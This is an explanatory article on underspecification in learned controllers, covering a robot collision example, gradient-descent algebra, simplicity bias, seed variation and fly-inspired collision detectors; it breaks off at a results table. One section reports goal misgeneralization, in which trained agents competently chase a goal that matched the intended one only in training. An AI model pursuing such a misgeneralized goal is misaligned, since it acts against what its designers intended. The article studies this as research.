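# Underspecification in learned controllers: which input features are learned when many are equally sufficient

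## What underspecification means for a learned controller

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different systems that score equally well on fresh data of the kind they were trained on, but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose engineers train a small wheeled robot to drive around a room without hitting anything. It has a camera and a few short-range distance sensors, and it loses points for every bump. After enough practice, it stops bumping into things. The engineers now know that it responds to something that goes along with an imminent collision, but not what that something is.

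At least four quantities in its sensor input would do the job alone:

- Apparent size: an object fills more of the image the nearer it is.
- Rate of expansion: the image of an object in the robot's path grows, and grows faster as contact approaches.
- Height in the image: with a level camera above a flat floor, the foot of a nearer object appears lower in the picture.
- Proximity reading: an infrared or ultrasonic sensor gives the distance more or less directly.

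If the obstacles are identical boxes and the robot always drives at the same speed, all four quantities reach their danger level at the same moment. A robot that uses any one of them to decide when to brake avoids the same collisions and earns the same reward. The reward depends only on what happens to the robot's body, so more practice in the same room does not favor switching from one quantity to another.

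A *controller*, or *policy*, is a system that turns sensor input into actions. In a learned controller, training sets the parameters, which are usually the weights of a neural network. A *feature* is any quantity that can be computed from the input and that the controller's output can depend on, whether or not it has a name. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the controller encounters in training and how often they occur. A feature f is *sufficient* if it alone allows full performance on the training task, meaning that there is some rule g for which the action g(f(x)) is as good as any available for every input x in the training distribution.

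Whether a feature is sufficient therefore depends on the room. If a lamp hangs from the ceiling at bumper height, height in the image is no longer sufficient, because the lamp doesn't touch the floor. If the room has boxes of several sizes, apparent size is no longer sufficient either. The same changes can serve as a *conflict test*, in which features that indicated the same action throughout training now indicate different ones, and the tester observes which feature the controller follows. For example, a box twice the usual size at twice the usual braking distance looks exactly as large as a normal box at the usual braking distance, so a robot that brakes for it is using apparent size.

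Changing the method of training doesn't remove the ambiguity. In supervised learning, a program adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the correct answers for a set of examples. In imitation learning, an expert's actions take the place of the correct answers, and the simplest version, behavior cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and expert actions, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) sets out. In reinforcement learning, there are no correct answers, and the program adjusts the parameters so that the controller earns more of a numerical reward through trial and error. Robot builders often like imitation learning because they don't have to design a reward, an advantage that *LeRobot* (2026), the paper on a software library for robot learning, points out. The ambiguity remains because a recording of an expert braking in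 time doesn't show why the expert braked.

### How little of the input a collision task needs

Real sensors provide far more than four quantities, and most of that information is not needed to avoid collisions. In *Move, Don't Think* (October 2026), Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated humanoid robots to dodge balls thrown from two to three metres away. Each robot had 64 proximity sensors spread over its body. The reward function added points for standing upright and for every moment survived, and subtracted points for drifting from the spot and for motor effort. No term referred to the sensors, so the reward did not favor any particular way of representing their readings.

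The team then varied the controller's input. In the raw version, each sensor provided an 8-by-8 grid of distances, for a total of 4,096 numbers. In the reduced version, each sensor provided only the nearest distance in its grid, which leaves 64 numbers and discards the object's position in the sensor's view. With the reduced readings and a sensing range of two metres, the median robot needed 770 training steps to dodge successfully in 10% of episodes. With the raw grids, it needed 2,970. (A step is 65,536 interactions with the simulated world, so these figures are roughly 50 million and 195 million interactions.) The reduced version reached 25% success after 1,026 steps, and the raw version didn't reach 25% within the 3,000-step limit.

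Sensors with wider coverage and a single reading each did better still. Robots that had them averaged a success rate of 0.522 over all of training, close to the 0.584 of robots given the ball's exact position. At a range of half a metre, even a yes-or-no signal from these sensors beat the distance reading.

This is good evidence that dodging needs little sensor detail, but weaker evidence about what the raw-grid robots lacked. The grids contain the nearest distances, so those robots had the same information but were slow to extract it with a very small network (two layers of 32 units) and a fixed training budget. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured speed of learning and ran no conflict test, so nobody knows which features their controllers ended up using. Still, the result bears on the wheeled robot. If 64 coarse numbers are enough, a controller with cameras and full grids has a great deal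 of surplus input that it could use to build another sufficient feature. Ease of learning is also a plausible tie-breaker, because representations that are equally sufficient for earning the reward can differ enormously in how fast a network learns from them.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; preprint 2020) gives the usual definition of underspecification. A pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the problem more plainly, as a gap between the requirements people have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces. For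 example, people want the wheeled robot to avoid hitting things, but the pipeline only enforces that it avoid hitting these particular boxes, on this floor, at this speed.

To expose the gap, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In one experiment they trained fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers on the ImageNet photo collection. On ordinary test images the networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so most practitioners would have considered them interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst networks were about ten points apart.

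All fifty models did badly on pixelated images because those images are harder and unlike the training photographs. Underspecification instead explains the spread in their results, which is some 24 times wider than on ordinary images. The closest parallel to the robot comes from another test in the same paper, on models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. In that test, the seed affected how much a model relied on signals about how the hospital was run relative to signals from the patient's body.

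McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran a similar experiment before the ResNet-50 one. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they gave 100 copies of the language model BERT further training on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that amounted to a conflict test, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but differ in meaning.

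Later work confirmed the pattern and measured it more precisely. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 smaller ImageNet networks and separated real differences in quality from the noise that any finite test set produces. On ordinary images the real differences had a standard deviation of only 0.034 points, against an observed 0.118, so most of the already tiny spread was noise. On three collections of systematically different images, such as sketches, the real differences were 0.18 to 0.26 points, which is five to eight times larger but still much smaller than the 2.4 points for pixelation, probably an extreme case. Jordan also found, with networks trained on a smaller image collection, that a tiny change to the starting weights causes almost as much disagreement as a new seed. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001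 produced a network that disagreed with the unaltered one on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from entirely different seeds.

In some systems, model size may affect how much training runs differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models trained from different seeds drift apart and then grow more alike again late in training, but small models never grow more alike again. However, the paper measured average agreement between the models' word-by-word predictions, and two controllers can agree on average while following different features in the rare case where the features conflict.

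Two results from November 2026 suggest the problem persists. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) covers 278 models that differed only in the seed of their first, general round of training (pretraining) and reached a similar loss in that round. After a second round on a specific task (fine-tuning), the median model scored 0.89 on data like the training data, but 216 models showed no measurable generalization beyond it and only three generalized very well. Neither the pretraining loss nor the ordinary test score predicted which models would generalize well.

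The other result concerns robot arms that learned by imitation. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four copies of one controller, SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations from different seeds. Their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%, but on the physical arm they began to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials. Ten trials is a small sample, and the seed differences for a second type of controller were within chance. A failure to start also doesn't identify which feature is responsible. Still, the result shows that an error score on recorded data can reveal little about how a controller behaves on the machine.

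Some robotics groups already select among controllers trained from different seeds. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some controllers for a peg-insertion task learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but tended to fail on hardware. The researchers therefore trained several seeds, added noise to the actions and kept the controller that coped best with the noise.

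### Underspecification, shortcuts, spurious correlations and misgeneralized goals

Underspecification is closely related to other problems, and writers often use the names loosely, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out. The distinctions matter because the problems have different remedies.

A *spurious correlation* is a property of the data, a link between a feature and the right action that holds in the training data but not in general. Steinmann and colleagues define it as a correlation between the target and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the way the designer intended, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious. They trace such correlations to two sources, both present in the robot's room. The base of a nearer object appears lower in the image because most objects in the world stand on the floor, while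 each distance corresponds to one apparent size only because the engineers bought one kind of box.

A *shortcut* is a rule that the trained system has learned and that works on the training distribution by using a feature the designer did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives an example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons, which were smaller, were in the other two. A network could sort the pictures correctly by shape, number of white pixels or location, and no test on similar pictures could tell these three rules apart. A plain network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

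People would call location a shortcut because they intended shape to be learned. Underspecification doesn't depend on what anyone intended. The robot's training procedure is underspecified if it can return either a controller that uses expansion or one that uses apparent size, even if the engineers don't care which.

A controller can also learn a shortcut without underspecification. Suppose the proximity sensor is noisy and the boxes are identical. Apparent size then predicts distance better in training, so a procedure that works perfectly will choose it every time. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of structural mismatch between training and deployment from underspecification, where the procedure may well be able to return a controller that meets all the requirements, but nothing ensures that it will. Better selection among finished controllers can help with underspecification,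 but a mismatch calls for different data or a different objective.

Underspecification can result in *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from a plain loss of ability, as when a robot in a new room gets stuck in a corner. In training, the coin in the paper's game had always been at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents dodged obstacles as skillfully as before but ran past it to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that this can happen even when the reward is entirely correct, and that which of two equally good solutions emerges depends on random effects and on *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and training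 method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Its definition requires only that the behavior be consistent with the wrong goal, not that the agent represent a goal internally. Describing behavior in terms of goals adds little for a robot that only brakes, but it matters more for a controller that performs long sequences of actions, because a skilled controller can then take many effective steps toward the wrong goal.

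Inductive bias also limits what retraining with new seeds can reveal. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), on medical imaging, models underspecification as the variation between seeds. This is practical and detects choices that depend on chance, but it misses any choice that a training procedure makes the same way every time. The agents of Langosco and colleagues pursued the wrong goal consistently across seeds, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image. If fifty wheeled robots trained from different seeds all relied on apparent size, they would all brake for the distant, double-sized box, and comparing them would show no variation between seeds.

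## How training picks among equally sufficient signals: a worked example

The wheeled robot's problem is simple enough to solve by hand if its controller is linear, meaning that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Let d be the closeness of the nearest obstacle, from 0 when it is far away to 1 at contact, and let the correct braking force equal d. The controller receives three signals. Signal 1 is the reading of an infrared proximity sensor, signal 2 is the obstacle's apparent size, and signal 3 is how low the obstacle's base appears in the image. The engineers have scaled all three so that each equals d exactly in the training room.

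The controller multiplies the signals by the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and adds the results, so in training its output is (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)d. This output is correct at every distance if the weights sum to 1. The weights (1, 0, 0) give a perfect controller that uses only the proximity sensor, (0, 0, 1) give one that uses only height in the image, and (5, −7, 3) give one that uses all three signals.

### Differences between starting weights survive training

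Gradient descent, the usual way to train such a controller, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If W is the sum of the three weights, the controller's error at closeness d is (W − 1)d, so the average squared error is m(W − 1)², where m is the average of d². This depends only on the sum of the weights, so its slope with respect to each weight is 2m(W − 1), and a step of size η adds the same amount, 2ηm(1 − W), to each.

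If all values of d between 0 and 1 are equally common, m is 1/3, and with a step size of 0.1 each step closes a fifth of the gap between W and 1. If a controller's weights sum to 0.6 at the start, the first step adds 0.027 to each weight, the second adds 0.021, and each later step adds less than the one before. By the end, each weight has gained a third of the original gap. The table shows two controllers with different starting weights, set by their random seeds.

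| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0.9, −0.3, 0) | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.8) |
| Sum at the start | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Amount added to each weight | 0.133 | 0.1 |
| Weights after training | (1.03, −0.17, 0.13) | (−0.1, 0.2, 0.9) |
| Output in the training room | d | d |
| Output if signal 1 sticks at zero | −0.03d | 1.1d |

Both controllers brake perfectly in the training room, so no test there can distinguish them. If the infrared sensor fails and signal 1 sticks at zero, controller A doesn't brake at all (its output is very slightly negative), while controller B brakes 10% harder than necessary. This difference comes entirely from the starting weights, since nothing in the task or the data favored one controller over the other.

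The same thing happens in any linear controller with more signals than the data distinguish. As *Direction Matters* (2020) explains, the gradient for each training example is a multiple of that example's input, so training cannot move the weights in a direction perpendicular to all the inputs. Here every input lies along (1, 1, 1), so training leaves differences such as w₁ − w₂ unchanged. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) likewise explains that the initialization sets the component of the weights perpendicular to the inputs, and gradient descent does not change it.

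Training therefore ends at the perfect weights nearest to the starting weights. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves this for small step sizes, using an identity that holds for every perfect weight vector. The vector's squared distance from the starting weights equals its squared distance from the current weights plus a sum that depends only on the errors made so far. That sum is the same for every perfect vector, so the one nearest to the starting weights is also nearest to the current weights. Once training has converged, the current weights are themselves perfect, so they are the perfect vector nearest to the starting weights.

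The starting weights in the table are large compared with the change that training makes. If both controllers start with weights a tenth as large, they end at (0.40, 0.28, 0.31) and (0.29, 0.32, 0.39), and with a dead infrared sensor they brake at 60% and 71% of the correct force. If the weights start at exactly zero, each signal contributes a third of the output, whatever the seed. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights toward zero during training, has much the same effect because it gradually removes the influence of the starting weights. This fits a result in the statistical survey *Deep learning* (2021) that gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution that ridge regression, a method that penalizes large weights, approaches as its penalty shrinks to zero.

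### A larger signal breaks the tie

Now suppose that the infrared sensor reports in different units, so that signal 1 equals 3d while the other two still equal d. All three still carry the same information. But the slope of the error with respect to each weight is proportional to the signal that the weight multiplies, so w₁ now changes three times as fast as w₂ and w₃. Training from zero ends at the weights (3/11, 1/11, 1/11). Since the controller multiplies w₁ by a signal three times as large, signal 1 contributes 9/11 of the output, or 82%, and the others contribute 1/11 each. In general, a signal's share of the output is the square of its scale divided by the sum of the squares of all the scales.

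Regardless of the seed, every controller that starts from zero relies mostly on the infrared sensor and brakes at 18% of the correct force if that sensor fails.

When the starting weights are not zero, the result depends on both scale and seed. If A and B start with a tenth of the weights in the table, signal 1 contributes 89% of A's output and 73% of B's after training, so both mostly follow the larger signal. With the full starting weights, it contributes 155% of A's output (the other two signals partly cancel it) and −3% of B's. The difference in scale is the same in both cases, but it decides the outcome only when the starting weights are small.

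Engineers can easily put three sensor readings on the same scale, but apparent size and height are harder to rescale in a network that takes raw images, because they are not separate inputs and their effect on the pixels depends on the scene. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) measured the effect of color in a collection of handwritten digits, where 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 90% of the digits from 5 to 9 were green. Color accounted for 25.43% of the variation in the pixels, and the paper argues that networks first learn whichever feature varies most. Color was not a fully sufficient feature, since it was wrong for 10% of the digits, but the mechanism is recognizably the same one that favored the larger signal.

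### Which extra demands narrow the choice

The engineers would like to rule out controller A before its sensor fails, but more practice in the same room won't help. Each training example can be written as a row of three numbers, one for each signal. The *rank* of these rows is the number of independent directions in which they point. If at least one perfect controller exists, the set of all perfect weight vectors has a dimension equal to the number of signals minus the rank. In the training room every row is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so the rank is 1 and the perfect controllers fill a two-dimensional plane. More drives past the same boxes would only add multiples of (1, 1, 1), so the rank would stay at 1 and the same controllers would remain perfect.

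Suppose instead that the engineers add boxes with different surfaces. A matt black box reflects little infrared light, so signal 1 varies even when the distance, and therefore the correct braking force, stays the same. Any weight on signal 1 then causes errors, so training pushes w₁ to 0, while w₂ and w₃ must still sum to 1. The rank rises to 2 and the plane shrinks to a line. Controller A ends at (0, 0.35, 0.65) and controller B at (0, 0.15, 0.85), whether the black boxes are included from the start or added after the original training. Both now brake correctly when the infrared sensor fails.

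A and B still differ, but it takes another conflict test to show it. If signal 2 reads zero, A brakes at 65% of the correct force and B at 85%. Boxes of several sizes would remove this difference too, leaving (0, 0, 1) as the only perfect controller. The new data eliminated the signals that the engineers happened to vary, without teaching the controller which signal is best. If the infrared sensor was the most trustworthy instrument on the robot, the engineers have trained the controller to ignore it.

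The engineers would not narrow the choice by also making the robot sound a horn, with loudness 2d, as it approaches an obstacle. The horn has its own three weights, which must sum to 2. The braking weights still only have to sum to 1, so A and B both remain perfect. Braking alone left two dimensions of freedom, and the two outputs together leave four. The choice is no narrower if the controller computes one number from the three signals, uses it for the brake and doubles it for the horn. That number still only has to equal d, and the same plane of weights achieves this.

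The black boxes and the horn illustrate two kinds of demand. A demand adds *work* if the controller has to compute or produce more, and it adds *separation* if it introduces situations in which features that used to agree call for different outputs. Only separation removes solutions for this controller, so the common idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions holds here only when the added difficulty includes separation. In practice, demands often add both. For example, a horn that must respond to an obstacle's size regardless of distance would need training examples in which size and distance vary independently, and those examples would also separate apparent size from closeness for the brake.

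Real signals are never exactly equal, but the differences between them affect the learned weights only if they are large enough or training is long enough. Suppose each signal carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The rank is then 3, and there is a single best set of weights, which shares the output equally among the signals. But gradient descent approaches it very slowly. With the step size used above, the sum of the weights gets halfway to its target in about three steps, while the differences between the weights take about 35,000 steps to shrink by half. A training run that stops when the error looks flat would leave the starting differences between the weights almost unchanged.

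### Deep networks usually favor one feature

A deep network transforms its input through several layers in sequence, so its error is no longer a simple function of a few weights, and no short formula gives the feature it ends up using. Researchers have instead trained networks on data in which several features predict the correct output equally well, then tested which feature each network uses. In most of these experiments, the result is far from random.

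Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors. In one experiment, they trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images in which two of the three features each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested how well a linear readout could recover each feature from the network's internal activity. Color was easier to recover than shape when the two were paired, and shape was easier to recover than texture. The ranking was the same in untrained networks, so training mostly built on what the architecture already made easy to recover. Sometimes training even made the less recoverable feature harder to recover than it had been before training.

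Being able to read a feature from a network doesn't prove that its output depends on that feature. Hermann and Lampinen tested for dependence more directly, using strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which needs several. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Once the easy feature agreed 80% of the time, a five-layer network relied on it more than on the more accurate hard feature. Independently trained networks also had more similar internal activity when the easy feature was useful than when they had to use the hard one. Networks trained to report both features had internal activity much like that of networks trained on the easy one alone, so the added task did little to balance the two.

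Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a test much like the conflict test for the wheeled robot. Their training images showed simple objects whose color, size, shape and orientation always changed together, so any one of the four was enough to identify the class. They trained three different architectures (a plain feedforward network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer), each from ten random initializations, then tested them on images with mismatched features. All three followed color almost perfectly. In the feedforward network and the Vision Transformer, accuracy for the other features was 33.3%, which is chance with three classes. The ResNet also picked up some size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking varied little across initializations.

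When Scimeca and colleagues made color vary at random so that it no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on size instead. As with the black boxes, separating the preferred feature from the label leads to the next most preferred feature, not the intended one. Scimeca and colleagues also prove a general rule that covers both cases. A network fits two sets of examples together exactly when it fits each set separately. More data can therefore never enlarge the set of solutions, and it shrinks the set only if some network that fits the old data gets the new data wrong.

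To explain the ranking, they measured each feature's complexity as the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Color needed 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, which was more than any network they tried had. They argue that weight settings that compute a simple function are vastly more common than those that compute a complex one, so training is more likely to reach a simple one. To support this, they took networks trained to follow a particular feature, disturbed their weights and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that followed color returned to it even after large disturbances, while the others tended to drift toward color. The match between the order of complexity and the ranking would be weak evidence on its own, because two unrelated rankings of four features agree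 by chance one time in 24. The retraining experiment makes the explanation more convincing.

Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. The most extreme demonstration is a 2020 study by Harshay Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and both halves predicted the label perfectly. Every network they trained used only the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class didn't change the output, and neither larger networks nor regularization led to the photograph being used. Combining several networks into an ensemble didn't help either, as one would expect if they all share the same bias. However, the 2026 paper reports that networks do generally pick up the photographs, if the highest-ranked components of a network's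 learned structure are taken as its most important features. A network may thus learn something about the photograph even when the photograph doesn't affect its output.

### Availability can outweigh accuracy

A network may rely on a feature because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties *predictivity* and *availability* and try to separate their effects. They generated data from two hidden features and made one more available by multiplying it by up to 64. They measured bias by comparing how much a trained network relied on that feature with how much a statistically optimal classifier would.

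When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When it was available enough, they relied more on it even if it was less accurate. This bias toward the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images of a circle and a square whose colors both predicted the label. A ResNet relied more on the color of the larger object, and when that object covered four times as many pixels as the other, it did so even if that color was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds, networks relied less on the background and more on the bird when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's color.

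They found that linear models have almost no availability bias, and that the bias appears once the network has a hidden layer with a nonlinear response. In the worked example, tripling signal 1 gave it 9/11 of a linear controller's output. The results differ because the data differ. Their two features were noisy and only partly correlated (0.6 within each class), so the data determined a single best set of weights, which a linear model can reach whatever the scales. The three signals in the training room are copies of each other, so the data don't determine how to divide the output between them. A linear model thus has a scale bias when its features are fully redundant, while a nonlinear network can have one even without full redundancy.

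For the wheeled robot, this suggests that a controller given a camera image and a single proximity reading would probably rely more on the image, because an approaching box changes thousands of pixels but only one sensor value. This is a guess based on experiments in image classification. The controller could easily rely on the proximity reading instead, since that reading gives the distance directly, while the network has to compute it from the image.

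Predictivity and availability are also hard to separate outside such controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability while varying its correlation with the correct label, and found that a stronger correlation made the shortcut more available. The measure could also miss the shortcut that the network learned later when a dataset contained two.

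### What counts as simple depends on the data and the optimizer

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the order in which networks favor features is less fixed than the studies from 2020 to 2023 suggest. From those earlier studies alone, one might predict that a network will use the simplest feature available.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compressing the labels into as few bits as possible. The total cost of relying on a feature has two parts. One is a fixed cost for describing the rule that uses the feature, and the other is a cost per training example for the mistakes that the rule leaves to correct. With N examples, the total is

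total cost = cost of the rule + N × extra cost per example.

Suppose that a crude rule takes 100 bits to encode and leaves 0.1 bits to correct per example, while an accurate one takes 600 bits and leaves nothing to correct. The crude rule takes fewer bits in total up to 5,000 examples, and the accurate one takes fewer after that. Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch features at the dataset size this kind of calculation predicts. They used colored handwritten digits, in which shape, color and a small watermark could each help predict the label. They estimated the number of bits separately for each feature, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The sizes at which the networks switched features correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976.

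More data didn't always help. It moved networks from color to the shape of the digit, the intended feature. But in a different setup, it later moved them from shape to the watermark, a complex feature that was more predictive but useless in new environments.

When features are equally sufficient, rules based on them leave the same loss per example. The second term is then the same for all of them, so the formula predicts that the network will learn the simplest rule however large N becomes. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's complexity from how many examples a network needs to learn it, so "simplest" here means quickest to learn. If their account is right, a robot that learned to brake by apparent size because it was easiest to learn will still do so after ten times as much practice in the same room. Their theory is limited to comparing rules that each use a separate feature, whereas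 real networks can combine several, as the linear controller does.

The optimizer, the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes, also affects which signal a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that has become popular because it trains networks faster. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the weaker ones later. Muon evens out its updates so that the network learns all the patterns at the same rate.

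Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a small image network on handwritten digits with one extra lit pixel, whose position also identified the digit. In a conflict test, the pixel indicated a different digit from the one in the image. The network trained with gradient descent relied more on the handwriting, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel, although both had seen the same data. Neither optimizer was better in general. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, gradient descent lost its advantage and Muon did better, presumably because the pixel had become the strongest pattern and gradient descent now learned it first.

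### When the seed decides and when the bias does

In the linear controller, training picks the same signal from every seed when the signals differ greatly in scale and the starting weights are small relative to the change that training makes. If the signals are nearly equal in scale or the starting weights are large, the choice depends on the seed. Deep networks seem to follow a similar pattern, with ease of learning in place of scale. Color is so much easier to learn than orientation that Scimeca and colleagues found networks learned color from every starting point. When the candidate features are equally easy to learn, as when game-playing agents can recognize their goal by any of several color channels, there is no strong preference and the choice can depend on the seed.

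*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well, one checking that a string has as many opening as closing parentheses and the other checking that they are properly nested. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The paper then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested, so the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

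Architecture, including depth, strongly affected which rule the networks learned, and in some cases nearly determined it. There were 90 networks at each depth. Of those with one layer, 61 accepted every conflicting string and none learned nesting. Of those with two layers, only 2% leaned toward counting. The networks with three layers varied: 20 followed the counting rule, 13 rejected at least 90% of the conflicting strings, as the nesting rule requires, and the rest fell in between. LSTMs, a different architecture, leaned toward nesting every time.

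Where the choice of signal was open, the seed had a large influence. Li and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately and found that they mattered about equally. Changing either one often moved the conflict test result by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90.

Weight decay reduced this spread, much as it erases starting differences in a linear controller. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer networks judged the conflicting strings by their first symbol, a third, cruder rule. With it, all one-layer networks used counting. Weight decay also pushed three-layer networks toward counting, but it pushed two-layer networks toward nesting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one of the rules is inherently simpler.

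Bias can also set the probability of each outcome while the random seed determines which one occurs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a small language model 80 times with different seeds and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies failed to learn the answer format. At 10%, the copies split into two distinct groups, one that had learned it and one that hadn't. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as random guessing or better, which requires knowing the format. A model three times the size succeeded reliably at 10%. These results show how a gradual change in data or model size can make an outcome that depended on the seed nearly certain. They are only indirect evidence here, because the experiments tested whether a model acquires a skill, not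 which of two sufficient features it uses.

In some cases, changing the seed doesn't change the solution at all. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to add up whichever of two noisy streams of numbers a cue selected. They used ten seeds at each of four starting scales, and all forty networks learned the same internal mechanism. To get a different one, they had to add a penalty for resembling a network they had already trained. The networks trained with this penalty solved the task in another way and sometimes performed better in conditions outside their training. The study compared internal mechanisms rather than input features, but it found an alternative solution even though the first forty networks had all learned the same one.

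When training stops can matter too. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) tracked language models as they learned a grammatical task that two rules explain equally well. Training error and ordinary test scores were stable and nearly identical across seeds. On sentences where the rules conflict, some models settled on one rule, but others kept switching between the two throughout training, so the rule they followed depended on when the researchers saved them.

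## Networks trained only to detect collisions: two opposite solutions

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions*, modeled small networks on a neuron in the fruit fly's visual system, trained them to judge whether an object would hit the fly, and counted how often each solution appeared. The fly's neuron solves the same problem, so it shows which solution evolved.

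A fly has more than 200 LPLC2 neurons, which together cover its visual field. They respond to *looming*, the spreading outline of an approaching object, and connect to the giant fibers, large neurons that trigger the escape jump. Each LPLC2 neuron has four branches. Each branch receives signals about motion in only one direction (up, down, left or right) and extends in that same direction, so the branch for rightward motion covers the right side of the neuron's field of view. When an object comes straight at the fly from the center of that field, its edges move outward and activate all four branches at once. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether training on collisions alone would produce this arrangement.

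### The task and the network

The training data contained four kinds of scene. In a *hit*, a sphere moves in a straight line toward the fly's eye. In a *miss*, it comes closer but passes by, and in a *retreat* it moves away. In a *rotation*, 100 objects of various sizes turn around the fly together, as the whole scene appears to do when a fly turns. Hits made up 25% of the scenes, misses and retreats 12.5% each, and rotations 50%. The spheres were equally likely to come from any direction.

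Detecting collisions is harder than detecting growth, because an object that will pass by also gets larger in the image. On a collision course, the object's edges spread outward around a fixed direction, while on a near miss opposite edges can drift the same way.

The network doesn't receive the image itself. A standard model of insect motion vision first compares the brightness of neighboring points over time and produces four maps, one each for upward, downward, leftward and rightward motion. Each unit in the network covers a cone 60 degrees wide, about the same as a real LPLC2 neuron, and has a *filter* for each map, meaning a grid of weights that determines how much motion at each position excites or inhibits the unit. In the simpler of two designs, the *linear* model, the output of unit m is

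rₘ = max(0, filtered motion in all four directions + b),

and the network's estimate is

probability of a hit = σ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M + c),

where b and c are learned constants and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. All M units share the same filters but face different directions. The four filters are also rotated copies of a single mirror-symmetric one, which leaves only 56 weights to learn. This symmetry did little to determine the result. As the published reviews of *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions* record, a single unit trained without it learned roughly symmetric filters anyway.

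The design did not determine whether the weights for rightward motion would be positive on the right side of the field, as in the fly, or on the left.

### Two hundred random starts

Zhou and colleagues trained each version of the network from 200 random starts. Some networks learned *outward* filters, which respond to motion away from the center of the field, like the fly's neuron. Others learned *inward* filters, which respond to motion toward the center. In roughly 5 to 15% of the linear model's runs, the weights ended close to zero and the network learned nothing useful. The table gives the counts for the linear model and for a second design, described below, which rectifies inhibition.

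| Model | Units | Outward | Inward | Neither |
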